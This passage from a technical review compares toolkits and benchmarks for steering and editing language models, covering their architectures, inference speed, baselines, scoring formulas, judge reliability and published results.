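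The parts are not fully independent, though. ActAdd's vectors are tied to particular token positions, and the toolkit adds them only during the first forward pass, when the model reads the prompt. CAA's single vector can act throughout generation. Swapping one estimator for the other therefore changes where the vector acts as well as the number of pairs. Both methods have a gate that is always open, so comparing their gates doesn't show this difference.

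Other methods intervene only when a condition is met. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a system for running this kind of intervention at high speed, gives the example of conditional activation steering. At one layer, the program compares the activation with a stored condition vector, which might represent a harmful request. If they match, it adds a refusal vector at a later layer in the same pass. The program therefore has to read the earlier layer before it changes the later one.

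Miehling and colleagues describe CAA as adding the vector at every position after the user's prompt, as in the original paper, but the code in their toolkit's CAA example sets `token_scope` to "all". If the setting does what its name suggests, the vector is also added to the prompt. Anyone who wants to follow the original paper should check this setting before running a comparison.

### Use cases, benchmarks and sweeps

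AI Steerability 360 separates the task from the method. A use case contains the test data, a function that produces responses and a function that scores them. A benchmark runs several pipelines on one use case and can generate more than one response to each prompt.

Users can fix a method's settings or give a list of values to try. A sweep over CAA's steering factor, modelled on the PASTA example in the paper, would look like this:

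```python
ControlSpec(
    control_cls=CAA,
    params={"data": pairs, "layer_id": 15},
    vars={"multiplier": [-10, -5, 5, 10]},
)
```

The benchmark tests each value and keeps the scores separate, which is more informative than a single number because a stronger intervention may improve the target behaviour while making the text worse. The user still has to choose the best value. Miehling and colleagues plan to add automatic selection, but they note that "best" is hard to define when there is more than one score.

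Sweeps quickly multiply the number of responses. The PASTA example uses six strengths and an unsteered baseline, each with ten trials, so every 100 prompts require 7,000 responses. Sweeping six strengths at each of five layers would raise the total to 31,000. Generation speed therefore limits how many settings and prompts a researcher can test.

### EasySteer and vLLM Hook: steering on a faster engine

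The toolkits described so far were built around Transformers, which gives easy access to a model's internals but generates text slowly. vLLM, an open-source inference engine, is much faster, partly because of how it handles the key-value cache, the stored results that save a model from reprocessing earlier tokens. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), vLLM splits this cache into small blocks, which wastes less GPU memory and leaves room for more simultaneous requests. On an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model completed 14.1 requests per second with vLLM and 2.8 with the standard Hugging Face pipeline, with responses of 256 tokens. The caption of the paper's table gives no batch size. At those rates, generating 31,000 responses would take about 37 minutes with vLLM and about three hours with the standard pipeline.

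Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that slow generation limits the size of their evaluations. Researchers should ideally measure the damage a steering vector does by running the steered model on large general benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but this is slow when every hook has to run through Transformers.

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is a framework that steers models inside vLLM. It keeps a list of the names that different model families use for their layers. When a model loads, EasySteer wraps each of these layers to change its output before it reaches the next layer. Users can restrict the change to particular positions, tokens or stages of generation. They can also apply several vectors at once and choose how to combine those that act at the same position, for instance by adding them or giving one priority.

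EasySteer can compute vectors as well as apply them. It supports CAA, linear probes, SAE features and learned methods such as LoReFT, the low-rank method from pyreft. It also has two versions of PCA, which differ more than their shared name suggests. Let *dₖ* be the difference between the positive and negative activations in pair *k*. "Diff PCA" works on these differences directly, as repeng does. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint first, which leaves the two vectors *dₖ*/2 and −*dₖ*/2. These always average to zero, so PCA has no mean to remove. Up to a constant factor, Center PCA looks for the unit vector *u* that maximises

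$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k (d_k \cdot u)^2 = (\bar d \cdot u)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d_k \cdot u)$$

The first term on the right contains the average difference. Diff PCA discards this average, as does repeng's PCA. Center PCA can therefore find a direction that all the pairs share, while Diff PCA can miss it if the pairs vary more in some other way. A paper that reports "PCA, run with EasySteer" should state which version it used.

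Xu, Mei and colleagues compared the speed of several frameworks on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and the prompts came from the MATH dataset. Each framework added a vector of zeros at all 28 layers and every token position. Adding zeros doesn't change the text, so every system had the same amount to generate. For responses of up to 2,048 tokens, they measured these speeds:

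| System | Batch size | One request at a time, tokens per second | In batches, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, no steering | Continuous | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| EasySteer | Continuous | 56.8 | 7,074 |
| pyreft | 256 | 27.9 | 653 |
| repeng | 64 | 34.7 | 317 |
| EasyEdit2 | No batches | 33.9 | None |

In batches, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng. With one request at a time, as in a single conversation, it was only 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the other three frameworks. Most of the large speedup therefore comes from processing many requests together. vLLM uses continuous batching, which starts a new request as soon as an old one finishes. With a fixed batch, new requests can't start until the longest response is done, and reasoning models can produce very long responses.

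How much steering slows generation also depends on the workload. For long responses in batches, steering every layer reduced vLLM's speed by 6.5%, and using three vectors at every layer reduced it by 9.4%. But for short single requests of up to 128 tokens, three vectors reduced it by 34%, from 67.8 to 44.4 tokens per second. EasyEdit announced expanded vLLM support in July 2026, so current versions may well be faster than the EasyEdit2 version in the table.

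IBM's vLLM Hook is a smaller tool, closer to an intervention library than to a framework for comparing methods. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that can record or change a model's internal states. Programs called workers do this inside vLLM, and optional analyzers use the recordings to calculate results such as a score for a suspected prompt injection. For steering, a configuration file gives the method, factor, layers and location of the vector, and users can override these settings for individual requests. Users have to compute the vector elsewhere, since that is outside the project's scope.

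vLLM Hook also has to work with CUDA graphs, which make the engine faster by recording a sequence of GPU operations and replaying it. An ordinary PyTorch hook is Python code and doesn't run during a replay. Version 1 builds the steering operation into the recording by default. Users can still install ordinary hooks, but then the engine has to run without CUDA graphs. Ko and colleagues claim that the default route has only a small overhead, but they give no measurements. For reading activations without changing them, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% with a different library, DMI-Lib.

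A hook moved from Transformers to vLLM can read an incomplete activation. As *VERS* (2026) explains, vLLM keeps the residual stream in two parts, which a program has to add to get the full activation. Ordinary steering can add the vector to either part, since the sum is the same. But an intervention that depends on the current activation, such as LoReFT, gives the wrong result if it uses only one part. The same is true when recording activations to compute a vector.

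### What a common interface makes equal

The frameworks cover different methods and control routes, and their coverage changes between versions:

| Framework and version | Runs on | Example methods | Control routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyEdit, README of July 2026 | Transformers | ROME, MEMIT, MEND, IKE, DoLa | Structural, input, output |
| EasyEdit2, paper of 2025 | Transformers | CAA, LM-Steer, STA, prompts | Input, state; output reserved |
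| AI Steerability 360, paper of March 2026 | Transformers 4 | CAA, ActAdd, PASTA, DeAL | All four |
| EasySteer, paper of 2025 with later revisions | vLLM | CAA, PCA, LoReFT, SAE features | State |
| vLLM Hook 1, November 2026 | vLLM | Activation steering with a supplied vector | State |

Two methods in the same framework can share a model, test prompts, decoding settings and scoring code, and users can easily add a baseline that shares them too.

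Training data is harder to equalise because the methods need different kinds. CAA uses contrastive pairs, while a prompt may need only a description of the behaviour. Xu, Wang and colleagues note that LM-Steer relies on datasets with several labels. If a researcher gives every method the same examples, some methods will get data that doesn't suit them. If each method gets the data it was designed for, a difference in the scores may come from the data. Both experiments are useful, the first for comparing methods on a fixed supply of data and the second for comparing each method together with its own data.

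Some methods also need resources that exist only for certain models. STA requires an SAE trained on the model's activations, and Xu, Wang and colleagues could apply it to Gemma but not to Qwen. An average over both models would therefore cover different tests for different methods.

Different methods are also hard to tune equally. If a benchmark tries six strengths each for CAA and PASTA, those values might cover the useful range of one method and miss most of the other's, because CAA's strength multiplies a vector while PASTA's changes attention. Xu, Wang and colleagues found that a larger steering factor doesn't consistently work better and that performance can have several peaks, so a coarse sweep may miss the best setting. LM-Steer is also sensitive to its training settings, so trying only different strengths would leave much of its tuning undone. Researchers can at least report how many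 settings they tried for each method and how they chose the range.

The same method name can also refer to different calculations in different frameworks. Xu, Wang and colleagues describe LM-Steer as a transformation of the output embeddings, whereas Xu, Mei and colleagues describe it as a change to the activation *h* at the final layer. If *E* is the matrix of output embeddings, the two are equivalent when *h* goes straight into *E*:

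$$E(h + \varepsilon W h) = (E + \varepsilon E W)h$$

Llama and Qwen models, however, normalise the final layer's output before it reaches the output embeddings. EasySteer's wrapper acts on a layer's output before this normalisation. If it applies LM-Steer there, the two versions are no longer equivalent, and a researcher comparing results from both frameworks could mistake the difference for an effect of the faster engine.

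## Which baselines and scores the toolkits supply by default

A toolkit that runs several methods doesn't necessarily supply a useful baseline. AI Steerability 360, for example, includes the unsteered model in a benchmark only if the user lists it as a pipeline with no controls. Benchmark codebases such as AxBench leave fewer of these decisions to the user, because they include the data, baselines, tuning rule and scoring of one large experiment. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer benchmark codebase, SteerScope, which compares 23 methods on the 2B and 9B instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models.

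### An audit of five toolkits

The table uses four labels. "Automatic" baselines run whenever the toolkit evaluates a method. "Published" baselines are part of the comparison in the toolkit's paper. "Supplied" baselines are already coded, but the user has to select them. "User adds" means that the user has to write the baseline.

| Baseline | EasyEdit | EasyEdit2 | AI Steerability 360 | AxBench | SteerScope |
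|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | Automatic | Published | Supplied, as an empty pipeline | Not in the steering results | Automatic |
| Random direction | User adds | User adds | User adds | Not in the steering results | Published, from shuffled examples |
| Fixed prompt | User adds | Supplied; user writes the text | User adds | Template only | Published |
| Prompt written by a language model | User adds | Published | User adds | Published | Published |
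| Few-shot examples | Supplied, as IKE | User adds | Supplied | Only inside generated prompts | Only inside generated prompts |
| LoRA | AdaLoRA, for two model families | User adds | As a structural control | Published | Published |
| Full fine-tuning | Supplied, for the layers in the settings file | User adds | As a structural control | Published | Published, for 20 concepts |

The EasyEdit column is based on its July 2026 README, and the other columns are based on the toolkits' papers. EasyEdit2 has gained AxBench-style evaluation since its paper came out, so its current code may supply more than the table shows.

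### What each baseline rules out

Scoring the unsteered model shows how much of the behaviour was already there. In the EasyEdit2 safety test, Xu and colleagues measure the percentage of outputs that a toxicity classifier rates below 0.5. On Gemma 2 9B, CAA scored 64.7%, only 6.4 points above the unsteered model's 58.3%. Leaving out this baseline probably matters less in AxBench, because an unsteered model will rarely mention the requested concept by chance. Some concepts turn up anyway, such as a programming concept when the question asks for code. SteerScope accounts for this by comparing each method with the unsteered model on the same prompts.

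A random direction tests whether any perturbation would have the same effect. If a random vector of the same size as a candidate refusal vector also makes the model refuse more requests, the extra refusals are no evidence that the candidate represents refusal. SteerScope creates this control by dividing the training examples at random into two groups, ignoring their labels, and running DiffMean on the groups. The resulting vector tends to point along directions in which the model's activations vary, which makes it a more demanding control than a vector of random numbers.

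The shuffled vector can still contain some of the concept. SteerScope has 72 positive and 72 negative examples per concept. If the split is into equal halves, the number of positive examples in one half has a standard deviation of about 3. A typical split might therefore put 39 positive examples in one half and 33 in the other:

$$\bar a_1 - \bar a_2 \approx \frac{39-33}{72}\,(\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}) = \frac{1}{12}\,(\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-})$$

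plus noise, where *ā*⁺ and *ā*⁻ are the average activations on positive and negative examples. The leftover part is as likely to point away from the concept as towards it, so it matters more for a single concept than for an average over 500. A researcher could avoid it by putting 36 positive examples in each half. In AI Steerability 360, the same control would need a new estimator that shuffles the examples, with CAA's other three parts left alone. For editing, the nearest equivalent would be a random weight change of the same size as the edit.

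Comparing a steering method with a strong prompt shows whether access to activations is needed. If the prompt produces the behaviour equally well and does no more damage, someone who can only send text to the model could get the same result. Wu and colleagues report that prompting ranked first in the published AxBench comparison, so omitting it would have given a very different impression of steering. Steering may still be useful where a prompt matches it because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a prompt has no explicit setting for continuously adjusting its strength.

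A few-shot prompting baseline tests whether putting the training examples in the prompt works as well as using them to compute a steering vector. Neither AxBench nor SteerScope includes this baseline as a separate condition. When DiffMean uses 144 examples and the prompt contains only an instruction, the two methods differ in their data as well as in how they act on the model.

Fine-tuning shows how well a model can do with the same data when its weights can change. Comparing SteerScope's full fine-tuning and LoRA baselines doesn't isolate how much LoRA loses by training fewer parameters, because the two also use different learning rates, and LoRA makes 24 passes over the positive examples while full fine-tuning makes 8. To save computation, Yang and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only 20 of the 500 concepts, so its average also covers a different set of concepts from the other averages.

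Baselines may get less tuning than the methods they compete with. SteerScope runs its prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning at one setting each, while most of the steering methods get 14 strengths. When it needs a single strength per method, it uses the one with the best average on the evaluation prompts themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be slightly optimistic, and it helps only methods with a strength to choose. The effort put into a steering method also affects its results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs came close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised pipeline selected and labelled their features.

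### Fixed and generated prompts

SteerScope has two prompt baselines, and Yang and colleagues credit both templates to AxBench. The fixed template is a single sentence with a blank for the concept. It instructs the model to answer with content related to the concept, even if that content is unrelated to the question or makes no sense.

In the generated version, another language model is given the concept and asked to write a prompt that makes responses refer to it, even where this seems out of context. The prompt may include examples, and the program puts it in front of the question. SteerScope generates the prompt with DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature 0, so the model always picks the most probable token. AxBench is older than DeepSeek-V3.2 and must have used a different model. Benchmarks that share a template can therefore test different prompts.

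Both templates put the concept ahead of the question, but they express this to different models. With the fixed template, the tested model itself reads that its answer needn't make sense. With the generated one, the writer reads something similar and may turn it into a more sensible instruction. This could explain part of the difference in SteerScope's results for the 2B model, measured on English questions with 50 concepts:

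| Change from the unsteered model, on scales of 0 to 2 | Fixed prompt | Generated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept score | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Loss in relevance to the question | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Loss in fluency | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The generated prompt did better on every row. Three of the steering methods in the same test had concept gains between 0.77 and 0.96, so whether they beat "prompting" would depend on which template a paper used. The published EasyEdit2 results cover only generated prompts. A paper that compares steering with prompting should print the prompts, or at least the template and the name of the model that filled it in.

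### Scoring an edit

Editing research has four standard measures. For EasyEdit's Watts Humphrey example, the tests might look like this:

| Measure | Test question | The edited model passes if it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Which university did Watts Humphrey attend? | University of Michigan |
| Generalisation | Where did Watts Humphrey go to university? | University of Michigan |
| Locality | What was Larry Bird's profession? | The same as before the edit |
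| Portability | In which state is the university that Watts Humphrey attended? | Michigan |

Each score is the proportion of tests that the model passes. Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answer to the original question, and generalisation measures whether it does so when the question is paraphrased. Locality measures whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Portability measures whether it can use the new fact in a further step of reasoning, which it can't do if it has only learned to produce a certain phrase after a certain question.

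Locality measures stability, so a correct answer isn't required. If *f* is the original model, *f*\* the edited one and *O* a set of unrelated questions, then

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{x \in O} \mathbf{1}\left[f^{*}(x) = f(x)\right]$$

where **1** equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. A model that was wrong about Larry Bird before the edit has to stay wrong to pass.

Using only one or two of these measures can be misleading. A method that does nothing gets a perfect locality score. A model that answers "University of Michigan" to everything gets perfect scores for reliability and generalisation, but fails the other two tests. Reliability can be tested with only the edit request, but the other measures need additional questions, so a run with a single request gives little information about side effects. The scores also depend on how the program obtains the model's answer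 and compares it with the target.

### The AxBench score for steering

Steering usually has no single right answer. AxBench therefore has an LLM judge rate each response three times, from 0 to 2. The concept score *C* measures how clearly the response contains the requested concept. The instruction score *I* measures whether the response relates to the user's question, and the fluency score *F* measures how natural the text is. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

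$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, *S* is zero, so a method cannot make up for an irrelevant answer by expressing the concept very clearly. For a response with scores of 2, 0 and 2, an ordinary average would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0.

A single response can get only five overall scores:

| Scores, in any order | Overall |
|---|---|
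| At least one 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

Of the 27 possible combinations of scores, 19 contain a zero. The judge's choice between 0 and 1 therefore matters much more than its choice between 1 and 2. For a response with two perfect scores, raising the third from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 points, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5.

The order of the calculation also matters. Suppose two responses have concept, instruction and fluency scores of (2, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 2). Taking the harmonic mean for each response gives 0 and 2, which average to 1.0. Averaging each component first gives (2, 1, 2), whose harmonic mean is 1.5. Averaging first can even produce a positive score when both responses score zero. Responses with scores of (0, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 2) each get zero because neither both contains the concept and addresses the question, but averaging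 their components first gives (1, 1, 2) and a score of 1.2.

SteerScope calculates an overall score for each response from its concept, instruction and fluency scores. Averaging each of the three across responses before combining them never gives a lower result, and it favors methods whose responses fail in different ways. Readers therefore can't calculate the correct overall score from the three averages alone.

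Overall scores from AxBench and SteerScope aren't directly comparable, even when they're computed with the same formula. AxBench chooses a steering factor for each concept, whereas SteerScope chooses one factor per method for all concepts. A method whose best factor varies between concepts will do relatively badly under SteerScope's rule. The wording of the judge's concept prompt also differs slightly between the two benchmarks.

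### How far the judge can be trusted

SteerScope uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with three prompts for each response. The concept prompt contains the concept and the response, the instruction prompt contains the user's question and the response, and the fluency prompt contains only the response. Each prompt requires a short explanation before the rating.

In the instruction prompt, the judge is told to consider only whether the topics match, regardless of how coherent or informative the response is, so the overall score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. If the question is about Spain's capital and the concept is the sea, a fluent response that names Barcelona and describes its beaches could get full marks. Yang and colleagues add tests of knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness for a similar reason.

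Yang and colleagues also describe how AxBench compared its judge with human raters. Five participants each rated 30 steered outputs from six methods, all on Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. The correlation was 0.57 among the participants and 0.58 between the judge and the participants. Yang and colleagues take this as support for using the same kind of judge in SteerScope.

The check suggests that the judge agrees with a person about as well as another person does. That agreement is only moderate, since a correlation of 0.58 means that one set of ratings accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. If we treat the 30 outputs as the sample size, a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from 0.28 to 0.78. The true interval depends on how many outputs the participants had in common, but the sample is too small to show that the judge is as good as a person to within a few hundredths.

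SteerScope collects ten responses for each of 500 concepts, so most random error should cancel out over the 5,000 ratings. Systematic error would remain. For example, if the judge overrates text that repeats the concept's name, methods that encourage such repetition would gain on every concept, and a larger benchmark would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

The human check can't rule this out. Each participant saw 30 outputs from six methods, or about five per method, which is far too few to measure a bias towards one of them. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so a judge that rated every output exactly one point above a person's rating would correlate perfectly with that person, even though the extra point could turn zeros into passes in this score. Yang and colleagues give only one correlation for the check, so we don't know whether the judge was better at recognising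 concepts than at rating fluency.

A more useful validation would compare the average human and judge scores for each method on a few hundred outputs, balanced across methods. Outputs near the boundary between 0 and 1 would be especially valuable. A laboratory that switches to another judge, concept set or language would need to repeat at least part of the check. EasyEdit2 lets users define their own concept for a judge such as GPT-4 to score, but users can infer little from the AxBench correlation about how well that will work.

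### Classifiers, n-grams and rules

For its main experiments, EasyEdit2 uses classifiers instead of a judge. The safety score is the percentage of outputs whose toxicity is below 0.5 according to the Perspective API, an online service for rating text. The sentiment score is the percentage of outputs that a Hugging Face classifier labels positive. Classifiers take little compute and apply the same criterion to every method, but each covers only the behaviour it was trained to recognise. The safety score also ignores how far an output is from the cutoff, so a toxicity of 0.49 passes and 0.51 fails. Nonsense would also pass if it were not toxic.

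Xu and colleagues therefore add a fluency score based on n-grams, short sequences of *n* words or tokens. Metrics of this kind typically measure entropy, which is high when the text contains many different sequences and low when it repeats a few:

$$H = -\sum_k f_k \log_2 f_k$$

Here *fₖ* is the share of n-grams in the text that are of type *k*. A response that only repeats one word scores 0, so this is a good way to detect the loops that excessive steering can produce. In the sentiment test on Qwen 2.5 7B, LM-Steer's fluency was 3.32, compared with 5.03 for the unsteered model. The lower score may well indicate repetition.

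However, entropy also depends on length. If every n-gram is different, 16 of them score 4 and 32 score 5, however well written the text is. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph would hardly lower its score and might raise it. In EasyEdit2's sentiment test on Gemma, fluency was 4.02 with generated prompts and 4.90 without steering, whereas prompting hardly lowered the fluency ratings from SteerScope's judge. The models and tasks differ, but one possible explanation is that the prompted answers in EasyEdit2 were shorter. EasyEdit2 and AxBench use "fluency" for different quantities on different scales.

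Rule-based checks need neither a judge nor a classifier. Miehling and colleagues demonstrate AI Steerability 360 with IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can verify. One prompt asks for an email of at least 500 words that includes "correlated" and "experiencing" and contains no commas. The same checker will always give the same outputs the same score, so rules are the most reproducible of these measures. But they work only for behaviour that someone can specify exactly, and a model could pass this check by repeating the two keywords 250 times each.

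Miehling and colleagues pair the rules with a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate a response. In their test of PASTA, instruction following was best at a strength of about 10 to 15. At higher strengths, both instruction following and response quality declined. Someone using only the quality score would have chosen weaker steering.

SteerScope has eleven measures of side effects, drawn from judge ratings, rule-based checks such as IFEval, and standard tests such as multiple-choice questions. It compares each score with the unsteered model's, converts the change to a fraction of the measure's full range, and averages the changes with equal weight. The average is convenient for plotting, but it can hide serious damage in one area. If a method raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by 55 percentage points and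 changed nothing else, its average side effect would be only 0.05.

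## What comparisons run in one codebase have found

Published results from EasyEdit2, AI Steerability 360, AxBench and SteerScope don't always agree. A steering vector beats a generated prompt in EasyEdit2's test, but prompting does far better than the same kind of vector in AxBench and SteerScope.

### Demonstrations by toolkit developers

To demonstrate EasyEdit2, Xu and colleagues tested four methods on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, first for making text less toxic and then for making it more positive. They built the safety vectors from 2,000 modified examples from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, and tested on 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model into toxic text. For sentiment, they trained on 2,000 film-review sentences from SST-2 and tested on neutral prompts from the LM-Steer paper. They applied CAA and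 STA 57% of the way through each model's layers.

In the table, "safe" and "positive" are percentages of outputs, and FL is the n-gram fluency score for the same test.

| Method | Gemma safe | FL | Gemma positive | FL | Qwen safe | FL | Qwen positive | FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.29 | 4.62 | 59.38 | 4.90 | 58.38 | 4.71 | 55.54 | 5.03 |
| CAA | 64.72 | 4.66 | 72.76 | 4.95 | 66.88 | 4.37 | 66.32 | 5.05 |
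| STA | 63.55 | 4.67 | 72.78 | 4.95 | – | – | – | – |
| LM-Steer | 63.80 | 4.42 | 60.38 | 4.15 | 73.47 | 4.43 | 59.38 | 3.32 |
| Generated prompt | 58.96 | 4.48 | 66.96 | 4.02 | 60.13 | 4.68 | 62.16 | 4.14 |

Every method improved on the unsteered model in every test, but no method came first in all four. CAA beat the prompt each time, by 4 to 7 percentage points. On Qwen, CAA improved safety but had the lowest fluency in that test, while the prompt hardly reduced fluency.

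Xu and colleagues report no random seeds or confidence intervals, but we can estimate the precision of the safety figures. All nine percentages correspond to a whole number of passes out of 1,199, cut off after two decimals. Unsteered Gemma passed 699 times, the prompted model 707 times and the CAA model 776 times. The 95% margin for a difference between two methods is about 4 percentage points, if we treat the outputs as independent. CAA's lead over prompting on Gemma is probably real for these test prompts, but prompting's gain of eight passes over the unsteered model could easily be chance. The differences between CAA, STA and LM-Steer on Gemma are also too small to rank them. The sentiment test's percentages are all multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 5,000 outputs, and in that case STA leads CAA by a single output.

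These margins cover only the test outputs. Another sample of 2,000 training examples would give a different CAA vector, and another run of the prompt generator might give a better or worse prompt. The published results don't measure either effect.

The paper is also unclear about whether the models were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Xu and colleagues call them Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the names of the pretrained checkpoints, and refer to them as "the base models", which can mean either models without instruction tuning or the models to be steered. The main test probably used pretrained models, because the case studies use the name of the instruction-tuned version, Gemma-2-9B-it. This matters most for the prompting baseline, because a pretrained model has learned to continue text and may not follow an instruction. Anyone building on these numbers can check the checkpoint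 names in the released settings files.

The PASTA sweep in AI Steerability 360 compares different strengths of one method and doesn't include a competing method. Miehling and colleagues tested strengths from 5 to 30 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct and got the best results at around 10 to 15. PASTA only emphasises instructions already in the prompt, so the unsteered condition is a prompting baseline, and the sweep measures what PASTA adds to it. The best strength was picked on the same prompts that produced the scores, so results on new prompts may be slightly lower.

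In a second experiment on the same model, Miehling and colleagues found that combining PASTA with DeAL could give a better balance of truthful and informative answers than either method alone. Both qualities need to be measured because a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to answer.

### AxBench: 500 concepts under one protocol

AxBench standardises much more of the experiment. Wu and colleagues designed the protocol as follows:

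1. Take 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for Gemma 2.
2. Have a language model write 72 responses that contain each concept and 72 that avoid it.
3. Use these examples to compute or train each method's intervention, at two layers in each of two models.
4. Generate responses to ten instructions per concept at each of 14 steering factors, and have a judge rate them.
5. For each concept, choose the factor with the best score on five instructions and report its score on the other five.

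A complete sweep takes 70,000 responses for each method at each layer.

The examples in step 2 affect what the methods learn. The template for the positive responses, which Yang and colleagues reprint, calls for text related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent" and discourages copying words from the concept's definition. A method that closely imitates its training data may therefore learn to insert the concept awkwardly and lose points when the judge rates relevance and fluency.

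Holding out five instructions doesn't guarantee a good choice of factor. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, an average over five responses has a standard error of 0.36, which is probably larger than many of the differences between neighbouring factors. Some concepts will get a poor factor by chance, which will lower the held-out score. Prompting avoids this loss because it has no factor to choose.

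The published averages, on the overall scale from 0 to 2, were:

| Model and layer | Generated prompt | LoReFT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | DiffMean | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
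| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

Full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it.

Prompting's lead comes mostly from its results on the 9B model. On the 2B model, LoReFT matched prompting, and ReFT-r1 at layer 10 was close behind. Prompting scored almost 50% higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while the scores of LoRA, ReFT-r1 and DiffMean rose only slightly or fell. This is possibly because the larger model is better at following instructions, which helps prompting directly but helps steering vectors much less.

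DiffMean beat the SAE at every site, the result in the paper's title. Jørgensen and Hansen later raised the SAE scores, though, with the supervised pipeline mentioned earlier.

The 2025 numbers are best treated as a starting point, since newer methods perform much better. According to Yang and colleagues, some recent activation methods now outperform prompting on AxBench's own measures. AxBench's only measures of side effects are relevance and fluency, so a method could rank first while damaging the model's knowledge or safety training. Several newer benchmarks cover parts of this gap. *SteeringControl* (2025), later renamed SteeringSafety, tests whether steering one behaviour changes others. FaithSteer-BENCH tests reliability under changing conditions, and SteerEval varies the type and specificity of the target.

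### What SteerScope measures

SteerScope extends the AxBench protocol to more methods and many more side effects. It uses 500 concepts from the same kind of SAE list, with new training examples written by DeepSeek-V3.2. In each pair, the two responses answer the same instruction. Its 23 methods belong to four families:

| Family | Methods | Source of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation-free | DiffMean, PCA, LAT, SAE, SAE-A, Spherical Steering, HiDRA, AUSteer | Recorded activations or ready-made SAE directions |
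| Directly optimised | Linear probe, SSV, ReFT-r1, LoReFT, RePS, A-PSR, S-PSR, ODESteer, StepODESteer | Training on examples of the concept |
| Hypernetwork | HyperSteer, FLAS | A network, shared by all concepts, that reads a description of the target |
| Other baselines | Generated prompt, fixed prompt, LoRA, full fine-tuning | The prompt or the weights |

Yang and colleagues add the shuffled-label vector described earlier as a random control.

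The suite has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the response expresses the concept, and eleven measure side effects. Two of the eleven are the judge's ratings of relevance and fluency, and the others cover language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, jailbreak success, and refusal of harmless requests. The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data the method needs, and how much the effect varies with the choice of examples.

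In symbols, the average side effect described earlier, which Yang and colleagues call the composite, is:

$$D_j(\alpha) = \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{c \in C_j}\frac{x_{c,j}(0) - x_{c,j}(\alpha)}{s_j}, \qquad \text{Composite}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j(\alpha)$$

Here α is the steering factor, *Dⱼ* is the loss on metric *j*, *Cⱼ* is the set of concepts tested on that metric, *x* is the average score for a concept, and *sⱼ* is the length of the metric's scale, which is 2 for the judge's ratings and 1 for everything else. The subtraction is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better, such as jailbreak success rate. A composite of 0.10 means the eleven metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their scales, and a negative composite means they improved on average.

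Varying the strength gives a curve of concept expression against side effects instead of a single point. Running every test on 500 concepts would take a lot of compute, so the slower tests, such as mathematics and jailbreaks, use 50 concepts, which are the same for all methods except full fine-tuning.

### The price of stronger steering

Yang and colleagues' main finding is that, in both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the generated prompt also had a larger composite side effect. Side effects generally grew with steering strength.

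A-PSR shows the trade-off most clearly. It learns a steering direction at every layer and a gate that adjusts the strength for each token. At its chosen factor, it raised concept expression, on a scale from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

The two ratings that AxBench uses, relevance and fluency, would reflect only about a ninth of that loss on the 9B model and a little under a quarter on the 2B model. In SteerScope's English test on 50 concepts, A-PSR lost 0.20 points of relevance and 0.10 of fluency on the 9B model. Divided by the length of the scale, these losses add up to 0.15, compared with about 1.32 across all eleven metrics (0.12 × 11). The shares are approximate because the composite covers more concepts, but they explain how A-PSR can beat the prompt on AxBench's overall score and still lose considerably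 on other metrics.

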